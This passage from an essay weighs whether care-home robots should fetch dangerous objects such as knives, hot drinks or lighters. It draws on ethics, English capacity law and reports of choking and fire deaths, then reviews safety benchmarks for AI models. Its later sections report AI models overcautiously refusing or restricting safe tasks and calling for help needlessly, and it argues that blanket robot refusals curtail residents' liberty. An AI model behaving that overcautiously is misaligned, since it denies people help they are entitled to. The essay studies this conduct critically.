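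This limit is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance whether an injury will be minor. The same stumble might bruise one person's knee and break another's hip. To use Sorell's rule, a robot would need an estimate of the probability of serious injury and a threshold, which has all the problems described above. Staying silent is also harder to justify in a care home than in a private house, because staff have to look for a resident who doesn't come back. Sorell's argument covers only competent adults, and some residents lack the capacity to make particular decisions.

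Still, the objection is convincing against the inaction rule. A robot doesn't injure a woman by letting her go for a walk, so a designer could accept Sorell's point and keep the injury rule. The tea is a harder case because the robot itself hands her something that could burn her. She asked for the tea and may know it is hot, but under an absolute injury rule her agreement doesn't count. Residents have accepted the risk of hot drinks all their lives, and moving into a care home is not by itself a good reason to take that choice away.

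### Maximising a person's options

A group at the University of Hertfordshire proposed replacing Asimov's laws with a quantity that a robot can calculate. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, define empowerment as the influence a person's possible actions have on what she can later perceive. For a single step, the formula is:

*E*(*r*) = max *I*(*S*; *A* | *r*)

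Here *r* is the current situation, *A* is the person's action and *S* is what she perceives afterwards. *I* measures, in bits, how much information *A* gives about *S*. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions, so the measure depends on what she could do rather than what she actually does.

If each action has only one possible outcome, a resident's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about. A woman in an armchair who could get to eight different places has three bits of empowerment. If a robot parks so that she can reach only two of them, she has one bit, and if she is unconscious, she has none.

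Salge and Polani propose that, instead of following the First Law, a robot should act to keep the human's empowerment high. In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but doesn't harm the robot. The robot scores best when it stands in front of the beam so the person can pass, and badly when it stands right next to the person, where it gets in the way. This behavior didn't require programmed rules about lasers or personal space.

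The method avoids the contradiction in the tea example because scalds and falls both reduce what the resident can do later, so the robot can compare the expected losses. It also gives the robot a reason not to lock her in her room. *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans*, a Scientific American essay about the proposal, explains that restraining someone reduces her empowerment in the short term, while a serious injury could remove it altogether. The robot could also push someone out of the way of a falling object, which a strict ban on pushing would forbid.

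But options are an imperfect measure of safety. A burn that hurts for a week may leave a resident able to do everything she did before, so it would hardly change her score. Giving her scissors would raise the score because she could do more things, even if she meant to hurt herself. The score can also depend on how far ahead the robot calculates. A steep walk opens up new places to go in the next minute, but it might lead to a broken hip and weeks in bed, which the robot would miss unless it calculated over something like a month. Salge and Polani recognise this problem and add that the robot needs a model of what the person can perceive and do. They present the method as a rule of thumb secondary to the robot's main task and do not claim it is a complete ethics.

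A newer objection is that a robot that empowers one resident may disempower others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to maximise one user's empowerment, using a closely related measure, on grids with walls and movable boxes. A bystander pursued their own goals in the same space. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment in 27% to 96% of the environments than they would have had with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. A care robot could do the same by moving a chair out of one resident's way and leaving it in front of another's door.

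Defenders can reply that the robot should count everyone's options. A different goal might well help, because Yang and colleagues found that the rate of harm to bystanders varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layouts. But counting everyone's options still leaves the question of whose count for more when two residents need the same narrow corridor. Grids with boxes can't show how often this would happen in a real home, but care homes have many shared spaces and people who need room to pass.

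### Prohibitions that can stay absolute

Some absolute rules are still reasonable. Huemer notes that zero tolerance of risk can be plausible if many actions have no chance of breaking the rule. A ban on causing harm is a poor fit, because almost any movement near a resident could cause it. It makes much more sense to ban unlocking the medicine drawer without a nurse's code, since a robot can carry towels all day with practically no chance of doing that by accident.

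Huemer discusses whether people could obey an absolute ban on *intending* harm, since they may know their own intentions better than the results of their actions. Critics doubt that people know even their intentions for certain. A robot has an advantage because its software can check a command before sending it to the motors. The robot can't predict whether a resident will spill her tea, but it can keep its gripper closed while a sensor reads above a set temperature. The sensor might fail, but engineers can measure how often that happens and add a second one.

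A prohibition must also do little harm when the robot obeys it in an unusual situation. "Never enter a bathroom while someone is inside" protects privacy and prevents collisions in a tight space, but it would also keep the robot away from a man who has fallen there and called for help. "Never touch a resident's neck" is sensible for a robot that brings drinks but not for one that helps people sit up. Rules therefore have to fit the robot's task, though Weld and Etzioni's example of never handling a gun would suit almost any care robot.

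A delivery robot might have a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as carrying scissors point first, driving with a person sitting on its base or releasing a drink above the set temperature. It can obey all of these by standing still. Robots that lift people can have fewer absolute prohibitions, because standing still doesn't guarantee that they comply. For example, if a robot's motors are about to overheat while it is holding a resident, it can't obey a rule never to put her down outside a bed or chair.

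Some recent work named after Asimov also has a narrower aim than preventing all harm. In *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots*, Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026) presented a device at Princeton meant to guard robots against dual use, in which people use a civilian technology for harmful purposes.

With the short list in place, the robot would not release a scalding cup to the resident, however often she asked. It would still have to choose between bringing a cooler cup, fitting a lid and calling a carer. To choose, it would need to estimate each risk, including the risk that she gets tired of waiting and stands up.

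## When a resident asks for a dangerous object

Whether a fruit knife is safe to hand over depends on who asks for it. A retired cook may want to peel an apple, while another resident may want to hurt himself. A temperature sensor can detect that a cup of tea is too hot to hand over, but no sensor can tell from the knife whether the resident will use it safely. Carers rely on what they know about the person. If a robot fetches the knife instead, someone has to decide beforehand how much of that knowledge it needs.

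### Danger depends on who, where and when

Here, an object is dangerous if letting a particular person have it in a particular place at a particular time creates too high a risk of serious harm without further precautions. The harm may be to that person or to anyone else who could get hold of the object. The place includes the other people and things in the room, and the time lasts until somebody takes the object away.

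Danger is therefore a relation between object, person, place and time, and changing any one of them can change the answer.

| Object | Usually acceptable for | Dangerous for |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit knife | a resident with steady hands who eats alone and gives it back | the same resident on a day when she is badly confused |
| Lighter | a resident who smokes outdoors with a carer nearby | a resident whose clothes have soaked up skin cream |
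| Hot drink | a resident sitting upright with a good grip | the same resident in bed, drowsy from a sedative |
| Tablets | the resident named on the packet, at the right hour | her neighbour, or the same resident if she has already had her dose |
| Toast | a resident who swallows normally | a resident who can safely eat only puréed food |
| Drink-thickening powder | a carer who stirs it into a glass of water | a resident who tries to swallow it dry |

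A robot with a list of forbidden objects would probably be too strict about the knife and too lax about the toast, since few engineers would think to list toast. Some objects are dangerous only in combination. *Polyethylene glycol (PEG) laxatives and starch-based thickeners*, a British medicines-safety notice, warns about mixing a common type of laxative with some starch-based drink thickeners. The drink may turn thin again, and a person who can't swallow safely may breathe it in.

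### Deaths from powder, food and fire

Dysphagia, or difficulty swallowing, may affect up to 30% of people over 65, according to NHS England's *Risk of death from asphyxiation by accidental ingestion of fluid/food thickening powder* (2015). Thickened drinks are less likely to run into the airway, but the dry powder used to thicken them can choke someone. The alert describes a care-home resident who died after swallowing powder that was within reach, apparently because it set into a solid mass. In a hospital, staff started a partially sighted patient on thickener because he swallowed poorly. His alertness came and went, and that same day he took the lid off a new tub and tried to drink from it.

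NHS England found no other relevant hospital case among the 90 incident reports that matched its search terms, but suspected that many went unreported because staff did not recognise the danger. Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust's *Safety alert for thickening drinks* lists confusion and impulsive behaviour as risk factors, and adds that drowsiness or poor sight may increase the risk.

NHS England's *Risk of death and severe harm from ingestion of superabsorbent polymer gel* (2017) reports that patients have also mistaken sachets of absorbent gel, which staff put in urine and vomit bowls, for sweets, sugar or salt. The gel swells in the mouth and can block the airway. After the 2017 warning, there were 12 more reports of patients swallowing the gel and two more deaths, according to a later alert reproduced by HCPA, an English association of care providers. A robot that recognises objects by shape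 could make the same mistake and bring one of these sachets to a resident who asked for sugar.

Ordinary food is dangerous for some residents. In 2017, staff at a home for people with learning disabilities gave a doughnut to a woman whose therapist had specified puréed food, and she choked and died, according to *Care provider fined £40,000 after resident with dysphagia chokes on doughnut*. An 86-year-old man in Selkirk choked to death on his lunch in May 2023, 16 days after moving into a home. Scottish Legal News' *Care home fined £16,000 after resident choked to death on meal* reports that his swallowing problems had been on record since 2019 and that he needed minced, moist food. This information didn't determine what he was served because the home's system failed that day, according to *Care home fined after resident choked to death on meal* (2026), a notice from HSE, Britain's workplace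 safety regulator.

Even suitable food can be dangerous for a resident who eats alone. CQC's *Former Chelveston care home provider and former registered manager ordered to pay* describes a man who could eat soft ordinary food but needed staff to watch him and encourage smaller bites. He choked at breakfast in January 2021, after two earlier choking incidents, and died that day. In Inverness, a 96-year-old woman choked on her evening meal in June 2022. Her care plan called for close supervision, but the two agency carers in charge of her unit's 12 residents did not know about it, according to HSE's *Fine for care home company after failures resulted in resident's death*. COPFS's *Care home sentenced for failings that led to woman's death* (2025) reports that she had been alone for up to 20 minutes when a carer came back with a drink. A robot might have let the carer stay in the room by fetching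 the drink, but using it to deliver meals might have left the woman eating alone every evening.

Whether a robot should bring a resident a lighter may depend on the resident's skin cream. Many creams for dry skin soak into clothes and bedding, and the dried residue makes fabric burn faster and hotter, according to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care in England. Washing does not fully remove the risk. London Fire Brigade (2022) reported that a 69-year-old wheelchair user died in a fire in March 2016 while smoking alone in the garden of a London care home. The home's assessment of his smoking risk left out his creams, according to The Care Home Environment's *BUPA fined £1m after fire kills care home resident*. His clothes also had apparent burn marks from earlier incidents that staff said they had not known about. A robot that checked only whether he was allowed to smoke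 before bringing him a lighter would also miss the risk from his creams.

Alerts and prosecutions mostly cover the worst outcomes, so they are better evidence of how people die than of how often they do. None of these deaths involved a robot, but they support the definition well for powder, food and flames. Applying it to knives, hot drinks and other people's tablets is a modest extrapolation.

### Accident, intention and other people

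If a robot brings a resident a fruit knife, someone could get hurt in several ways. The resident might cut her thumb by accident or harm herself deliberately. She might hurt another resident, perhaps because she is frightened and mistakes him for an intruder. Or she might peel her apple and doze off, and a neighbour with dementia might pick up the knife an hour later.

These cases call for different precautions. A small peeler with a guard, a firm table and a good lamp make an accident less likely. They do little for a resident who intends to harm herself, because she needs a person to come and talk to her, and staff who know her care plan. To protect another resident, staff need to know about tensions between the two residents, including recent ones. Preventing later access mostly requires collecting the knife on time, which a robot could do more easily than the other tasks if it can still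 find the knife.

The robot may hear exactly the same words in all four cases, and the facts that distinguish them are in care records, in what staff have noticed and in the room. A resident can accept the risk of cutting her own thumb, but she can't accept a risk on behalf of a neighbour who might find the knife.

### The barrier a robot removes

Homes protect residents from many dangerous objects by keeping those objects out of reach. Salisbury, for example, advises keeping thickening powder out of the reach of vulnerable patients. Nearly everything is already out of reach for a resident who can't leave her bed, so staff may never have had to think about what she would do with a knife.

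A robot that takes a resident's orders extends her reach to every shelf it can drive to and grip from. If her risk assessment dates from before the robot arrived, it may rate the danger from kitchen knives as low because she can't get to the kitchen, and nobody will notice that this reason no longer holds. The home would need to reassess every resident who can give the robot orders, including those who seemed safest because they could move least.

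Using a robot also removes an informal check by staff. A carer who brings a knife can see whether the resident has been crying, or whether another resident is wandering about the room and picking things up. She can stay for five minutes and then take the knife away. At night, when there may be only one carer for the whole floor, the robot may deliver the knife with no staff in sight.

However, getting past barriers is the reason for having such a robot. A woman who has waited half an hour every afternoon for someone to pass her a book will be glad that the robot can bring it to her. A robot connected to the care records could also check each item against the resident's diet when the carers are new, a safeguard that the Inverness home lacked. This would work only if the records were correct and covered the danger of the item requested. They might not mention, for example, that a lighter is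 dangerous for a man who uses skin cream.

### A knife to peel an apple

The apple and the knife make a useful test because the request is so ordinary. An 82-year-old woman in a care home can't get out of bed without help, but her hands are steady. She has an apple and asks the robot to bring her a knife to peel it. Consider four versions of her situation:

- She is mentally well and has peeled apples all her life.
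- She has dementia that varies during the day. She is usually clear in the morning and often confused by evening.
- She is clear-headed, but told a nurse last week that she was having thoughts of suicide.
- She is mentally well, but a confused neighbour has come into her room and is picking things up.

Suppose two women in a care home each ask for a knife to peel an apple. One is well, and the other has dementia that varies during the day. A good carer would probably fetch the knife for the first woman. For the second, the carer would check how she is at that moment, stay until the apple is peeled, and then take the knife away, because she may be more confused by evening.

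When the woman with recent suicidal thoughts asks for a knife, a carer would bring the apple already peeled, sit with her because she needs company more, and let the nurse know. A robot can do part of this by calling a carer promptly, but it should not announce the reason in front of visitors. For the woman with the confused neighbour, the easiest solution may be to help the neighbour back to his own room first.

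### The capacity to decide

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information needed for a particular decision and to communicate a choice. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, an adult lacks capacity only if her inability to decide results from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so stubbornness alone isn't enough. Others must assume that she has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it, and they must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to. An unwise decision alone doesn't show that she lacks capacity. If she does lack it, others must act in her best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would achieve the same purpose.

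The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* state that a person with capacity is entitled to make "irrational or eccentric decisions", even if others think those decisions are bad for her. Peeling an apple in bed when kitchen staff would slice it is a very mild example.

Capacity is specific to each decision. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Simple guides Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives the example of a person who can't decide complex financial questions but can decide what to buy at the local shop. To decide about the knife, the resident needs to understand that it is sharp, that she could cut herself and that somebody else could peel the apple. A woman with dementia may understand this easily in the morning even though her daughter has looked after her savings for years. A robot that refused knives to everyone with a diagnosis of dementia would therefore apply the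 wrong test.

These duties fall on the people who run the home and care for her, since a robot has no legal duties. It also can't assess capacity reliably. The presumption of capacity gives it a sensible default, which is to treat a resident as capable of everyday decisions unless staff have recorded a specific reason not to. This default is harder to apply to the woman whose dementia varies, because a note written on Monday morning may be wrong by the evening.

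A resident with capacity has the right to make unwise decisions, but that doesn't oblige anyone to supply whatever she asks for. The woman with suicidal thoughts may well have capacity to decide how to eat an apple, but the home still has a duty of care towards her. Her capacity also has no bearing on the danger to a confused neighbour who is in the room.

### For fetching the knife, and against

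A strong argument for fetching the object is that adults take ordinary risks with sharp and hot things every day. If a resident with mental capacity is allowed to do the same, and she can't get a knife only because she can't walk, then a robot that brings it is making up for her disability. If the robot refuses, she has to ask permission to peel an apple, while a resident who can walk to the dining-room drawer does not.

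Many homes may keep sharp knives away from all residents, so the woman who can walk doesn't get one either. That is a fair objection to fetching a knife, but the home's rule then needs its own justification. The robot also can't verify that the resident has capacity or wants to peel an apple. A shop assistant who sells her a knife can't verify this either, but a care home has a duty to look after her and a shop doesn't. The argument for fetching the knife is convincing for the woman who is well and alone. For the woman whose dementia varies, the robot needs help from staff. The argument fails while the confused neighbour is within reach of the knife.

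People who want the robot to refuse everyone who asks for a dangerous object can argue that a wrong delivery could lead to a death, while a wrong refusal might only mean that a carer peels a resident's apple. Suppose, for illustration, that one knife request in 5,000 would end in serious harm. A robot that never carries knives would prevent that harm but needlessly refuse the other 4,999 requests, and many relatives would accept that trade-off.

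But staff already know much about who is at risk. Suppose their records flag one request in 20, and those include 90% of the dangerous ones. If the robot refuses only the flagged requests, it turns down 250 of 5,000, and the risk for each of the others falls to about one in 47,500. The 90% figure is probably optimistic for suicidal intent, which even experienced staff often fail to foresee. The calculation still shows why individual information is useful, and the remaining risk may be low enough to manage by using a peeler or having a carer nearby.

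Refusals also do more harm as they add up. Each one may seem minor when the robot makes it, like refusing a knife to peel an apple, but a resident who can't get a knife, a hot drink, a lighter or her embroidery scissors has lost much of what she used to do for herself. She may also try to get up and fetch what she wants herself, as the woman who wanted tea might have done.

How the robot refuses also matters, because repeating "I cannot do that" to a frightened resident may leave her more agitated than before. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a dialogue agent with simulated dementia patients so that student caregivers could practise with it. The agent receives the same fixed penalty for permitting something unsafe as for coercing a patient whose distress then escalates, and good performance elsewhere can't offset it. The agent had no body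 and the patients were software, so the study didn't test requests for dangerous objects in real care homes. It is still a useful precedent for counting a badly handled refusal as a safety failure.

### Should autonomy come before safety?

Before he objected to the First Law for care robots, the philosopher Tom Sorell worked out a fuller position with the medical ethicist Heather Draper. In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014), they propose that a companion robot's design should promote six values: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. Autonomy is choosing one's own goals and means, independence is being able to act on those choices without other people's permission, help or resources, and enablement is having access to the means. Bringing the resident the knife serves these three values, but refusing may serve safety.

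When the values conflict, Sorell and Draper hold that autonomy should normally prevail. If an older person would rather be bruised for a week than stay in her chair or use a walking frame, the robot should not interfere with her decision to get up. They would also let her switch off its reminders to use the frame. They accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90, but warn that setting the threshold for intervening too low would undermine her autonomy altogether.

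They make an exception for threats to life. A robot should refuse an openly suicidal request even from a competent person, they argue, because it would not normally be able to tell that she is competent. This is persuasive, but it needs a limit. A robot usually can't tell whether someone asking for a knife is competent either, so without a limit it would have to refuse every request for one. An openly suicidal request states a fatal purpose, while almost everyone who asks for a knife to peel an apple intends only that. The robot's inability to judge competence should therefore count for more as serious harm becomes more likely. A record of recent suicidal thoughts makes harm likely enough to involve a human, even when the resident says the knife is for peeling fruit.

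Sorell and Draper wrote about older people with capacity, especially those who live alone in their own homes. They contrast their robot with one shared between rooms on a care-home corridor. In a private flat, there is often nobody else to find the knife. Their conclusion applies well to a resident who has capacity and is alone, but it gives little guidance when her choice endangers a neighbour or when she may lack capacity by evening.

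Draper and Sorell later compared their view with the opinions of possible users in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (2016), which reports on 21 focus groups with 123 older people, informal carers and professional carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Participants tended to agree that autonomy often comes first, except in certain cases involving safety. They preferred compromise, persuasion and negotiation to having either side simply win.

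Fetching even a harmless object can harm a resident. In one scenario, Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers, asks the robot for bottled water. Her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen with the robot and let it carry the drink back, because moving about helps the ulcers heal. Marie is afraid of falling and finds walking uncomfortable. A list of dangerous objects would not include water, and refusing to bring it could leave her thirsty. A compromise seems better than a rule here, and perhaps Marie could walk with the robot once a day and have it fetch her other drinks.

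Participants also considered what a user and the robot's provider would have agreed to before the robot arrived. In a care home, they could actually make such an agreement and put it in writing. The woman with varying dementia could say, while lucid, that she wants to keep peeling her own apples but that a carer should do it when she is confused. Staff would have to revisit the agreement as her illness progresses.

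### Who owns the robot

The Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank on robot ethics, polled people about requests for things that harm a person slowly. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the results from 325 responses. In the first case, Emma is a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too unwell to fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her care robot to bring her alcohol. In the second case, Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old recovering from a stroke, asks his robot for junk food.

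More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. Almost half of those who said the patient's own robot should always obey switched to never when it belonged to someone else. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents were evenly split.

The ownership effect is large, but the sample can't show what the public thinks, let alone care-home residents. Robohub's article doesn't give the respondents' ages, countries or experience of care, and people who answer a poll on robot ethics are probably unusually interested in robots. The respondents judged short stories about people at home. They also saw both kinds of ownership, which may have encouraged them to answer differently for each.

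The respondents' comments are more useful than the percentages. Some said that people may do as they like with their own property, and others said that the robot should do whatever is best for the patient. A third group wanted a compromise. One of them suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey, and another suggested that the patient and doctor program it together. Refusing twice before obeying might suit Emma, because the harm from her drinking is long-term and she knows about it. The same rule would be dangerous for a resident who may be about to hurt herself, because she would learn that the robot gives in if she keeps asking.

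A care home will usually own or rent the robot. It can reasonably limit what the robot does, for instance to avoid damage or injury to others, but ownership gives it no special authority over whether a competent resident peels an apple. If it did, a resident would lose her say in the decision because she can't afford a robot of her own, even though her fees help to pay for the home's.

### When a refusal restricts liberty

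In *Granny and the robots*, Amanda and Noel Sharkey listed loss of personal liberty among six main ethical concerns about robot care. A robot's refusal can restrict a resident to different degrees. If it won't carry knives but a carer brings one within minutes, she is only slightly inconvenienced. If no carer is available and the robot is her only way of getting things, its refusal effectively determines what she can have. Taking a knife out of her hand or blocking her way to the kitchen goes well beyond refusing.

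In British mental health care, a blanket restriction is a rule that limits the liberty or other rights of all patients, or a whole class of them, without individual risk assessments to justify it. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Trust's *Safe Use of Blanket Restrictions* (2026) takes this definition from the Mental Health Act code of practice and applies it to all the trust's services, not only its hospital wards. A robot that refuses knives to everybody could meet the definition if residents have no other practical way to get one. The restriction would then come from a setting in the robot's software instead of a ward rule, and staff might not know the setting was there.

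Some restrictions that apply to everyone are necessary. Restraint Reduction Network (2021) distinguishes restrictions that follow from national law or guidance, such as rules on weapons and drugs, from local limits on things like mealtimes, possessions and access to the kitchen. Staff, families and people with experience of care told the network that some places attribute such limits to arbitrary health and safety rules. Two directors at the Care Quality Commission, quoted in Learning Disability Today, describe subtle restrictions as "day-to-day responses to perceived risk or lack of time". One example, according to Healthcare Conferences UK's summary of the commission's work, is stopping people from making hot drinks after a certain hour. A robot that stops serving tea at nine because only one carer is on duty would enforce the same restriction.

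Psychiatric services control access to everyday objects. RDaSH, an NHS mental health trust in northern England, lists lighters, cutlery and glassware among the items staff may restrict, depending on policy and on each patient's risk assessment and treatment plan. The policy is good evidence that restrictions can be tailored to each patient, but it doesn't measure how many injuries they prevent. Restricting access to dangerous means is a well-supported way to help prevent suicide across whole populations, partly because suicidal crises often pass. It is much less certain how much controlling ordinary objects adds on a staffed ward, or in a care home with a robot. That uncertainty is a poor reason to bring the knife to the woman with recent suicidal thoughts, since a carer could bring her a peeled apple instead with little inconvenience to her.

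English law treats a *deprivation* of liberty as more serious than a restriction and requires formal safeguards for it. The difference is one of degree. To identify a deprivation, courts had asked since 2014 whether a person without capacity was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. The UK Supreme Court overruled that test in June 2026, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. Courts and care providers must now look at the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff carry them out. Refusing a resident a knife would almost never amount to a deprivation by itself, because this area of law concerns physical confinement.

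The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), adds that a limit resulting from a person's own illness is unlikely to count as a deprivation of liberty. A home might argue that its robot leaves a bedbound resident no less free than she was before. That argument works for the knife, but it works less well if the robot replaced carers who used to fetch things for her, because she then has less access than before and her illness isn't the reason.

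The judgment also gives weight to the wishes of people who lack capacity. A person with a basic awareness of her living arrangements may be able to consent to them by showing that she is content. But the guidance warns that compliance does not automatically mean consent. If a robot's log shows that a resident has stopped asking for things, she may be content or may have learned that asking is pointless.

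Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The government expects far fewer formal authorisations in the long term. This probably means that outsiders will look less often at how a resident lives, and so have fewer chances to notice what a robot has been refusing her.

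A robot may threaten a resident's liberty most clearly when it refuses to bring an everyday object that nobody would lock away. Suppose a resident who often falls asks for her walking frame. She needs it to leave her room, but she could break a hip using it. If the robot always refuses for her safety, and no carer comes to walk with her, it is keeping her in the room against her will.

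## How well AI models recognise physical danger

A robot that offers residents a fixed menu of ten objects doesn't need to recognise danger, because its designers can check every object beforehand. They can't do this once residents can ask for anything in their own words. The robot then has to distinguish a request for a resident's own walking frame from a request for her neighbour's, and a sachet of sugar from a sachet of absorbent gel. Newer fetching robots use AI models trained on large amounts of text and images to make these distinctions.

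Engineers use the term semantic safety for avoiding harm that depends on what objects and actions mean in context, as well as avoiding collisions. Nobody could list in advance all the rules this requires. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, a 2025 paper by Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives examples such as keeping a soft toy off a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

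### From a spoken request to a moving arm

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, splits the work between two kinds of model. A reasoning model takes in speech, text and live video, plans the task and tracks its progress. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a short instruction into motor commands. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the reasoning model directed Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a popcorn snack.

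If a resident asked a robot of this kind for a fruit knife, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The reasoning model receives her words, the camera images and any written instructions from the maker or the care home.
2. It accepts or refuses the request, or asks a question. If it accepts, it divides the task into steps, such as driving to the kitchen, finding the knife and bringing it back.
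3. It hands each step to the action model or to a navigation program.
4. Conventional control software keeps the arm from hitting things and limits its force.
5. The reasoning model watches the video and decides whether the step has worked, needs repeating or has become unsafe.

The judgement about the knife has to come mainly from the reasoning model. Google DeepMind (2026) recommends using its smaller action model, which runs on the robot itself, with a reasoning model for semantic safety, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms in the hardware.

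AI models still have difficulty following a task on video. Hansen and Xu report that the reasoning model correctly identified which fifth of a task a video frame came from 57.4% of the time. It did better at timing key events, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. Its average error was 0.96 seconds, which is long enough to overfill a cup.

### Hospital injuries as test questions

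For the ASIMOV benchmark, Sermanet and colleagues started from injury reports, since researchers can't stage thousands of real accidents to test whether a robot would foresee them. About 100 American hospitals with emergency departments send these reports to a national database. The researchers used an AI model to turn the reports into short scenes with instructions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one scene, a 68-year-old woman wants something from the top shelf of her closet, and the instruction is to stand on the very edge of a chair. The tested model has to classify the instruction as undesirable or not.

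The whole collection contains about 2.9 million instructions, nearly all of them for training, and people labelled 1,140 of them. On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 89.7% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 90.6%, while random guessing scored 49.2%. Both models are now outdated, and some of the questions were easy, such as one where the instruction for a man slicing carrots was "Forget to use the guard."

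*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the ASIMOV benchmark. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos, and 164 images that are each paired with a physical limit of the robot, such as the heaviest object it can lift. Five people answered the safety questions for each written scenario and each video. The researchers tested the leading models of September 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

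| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | text | 92.3% correct on average for the three models |
| Say whether the risk is severe | text | 88.7% correct on average for the three models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | text | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge how severe the risk is after the action | text | 66% correct for the top models |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury | video | within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
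| Point only to objects that respect the robot's limits | images | violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models were better at naming a danger than at judging how an action would affect it, which matters because robots have to act. They also recognised risks less accurately in video than in written scenarios, with accuracy 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. Written scenarios are easier because the writer has already picked out the signs of danger, such as a resident's shaking hand. Smaller, faster models generally scored even lower, but a robot may need one to react quickly or to keep working when the wireless network fails.

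These figures are more than a year old. Hansen and Xu report that Google's 2026 reasoning model does better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and let it resume work only once the area was clear. Stopping near people is useful in a corridor, but a robot bringing tea has to come close to the resident. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to its tools, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain.

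Questions about a single scene don't cover hazards that a robot creates during a task. If a robot heats soup for a resident, the stove is safe at the start but dangerous afterwards unless the robot turns it off. The robot can forget to do this even if it would answer every question about hot stoves correctly. IS-Bench, which Lu and colleagues released in 2025, covers such risks in household tasks, according to the review *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026).

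### Seeing the danger and choosing the wrong remedy

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tests how AI models respond to physical danger, using 1,092 tasks based on single images and 540 based on sequences of two to eight frames. A model can proceed, proceed with precautions, ask for missing information or refuse. In the sequences, where something may already have gone wrong, it can also recover by itself or call a person. To get a task right, it must choose the correct response, identify the danger and propose a workable next action.

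Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 16 existing models, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%. Claude's results on single images show where it lost marks:

- It chose the correct type of response in 72.6% of tasks.
- It also identified the danger in 69.6%.
- It also proposed a workable way of handling it in 56.1%.

When Claude chose the right response, it nearly always had the right reason, but it often got the practical details wrong. GPT-6 Astra had similar trouble with sequences that called for precautions. When it chose the right response and identified the danger, it still handled 27.1% of cases wrongly. A care-home robot with this problem might correctly decide to take precautions when bringing tea to a resident with a tremor, but then serve it in an open cup, filled slightly less than usual.

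Most of the leading models' errors were overcautious. Claude never agreed to a harmful goal in this test, and GPT-6 Astra did so in at most about 1% of cases. But on single images, Claude restricted 49.2% of the tasks that were safe to carry out as asked, and GPT-6 Astra restricted 41.7%. A restriction could be a refusal, an unnecessary question or an unneeded precaution. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, a home with 20 safe deliveries a day would have about eight of them restricted. The real number might be lower, because a test full of hazards probably contains more doubtful-looking scenes than routine deliveries do.

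Safety training can increase unnecessary calls for help. Cui and colleagues trained a small open model on 40,000 safety examples, and its score on single images rose from 37.3% to 52.2%. In the sequences, however, it called for a person in 55.6% of the failures that the robot could have fixed by itself, up from 7.1%. At night, such a call could take the only carer on the floor away from another resident.

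The test used generated images and no robot. Another AI model, GPT-5, graded the explanations and proposed actions, and its grades matched those of human graders in about 93% of sampled cases. When three more experts labelled the correct type of response for a sample of tasks, their majority view matched the official answer in 94.0% of the single-image tasks and 91.7% of the sequences. Disputed answers therefore explain only a small part of the models' shortfall.

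### Current models in control of a robot arm

In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had current models carry out tasks from their RoboRisk benchmark, which has 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a real tabletop robot arm. Some requests are harmful from the start, such as putting a phone in water. In other tasks, the danger lies along the route, appears partway through, comes from a misleading note in the scene or depends on something the user said earlier. The researchers counted potential harm as a failure, so a robot that carried a knife over somebody's hand failed even if it didn't drop the knife.

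Each model was tested with and without a set of safety checks called LEASH. In LEASH, a second, faster AI model scores the safety of the request and each proposed action, and does so again just before the gripper opens or a liquid pours. If the score is too low, the request ends or the robot has to find another way.

| Model | Harm in simulation | With checks | Harm on the real arm | With checks |
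|---|---|---|---|---|
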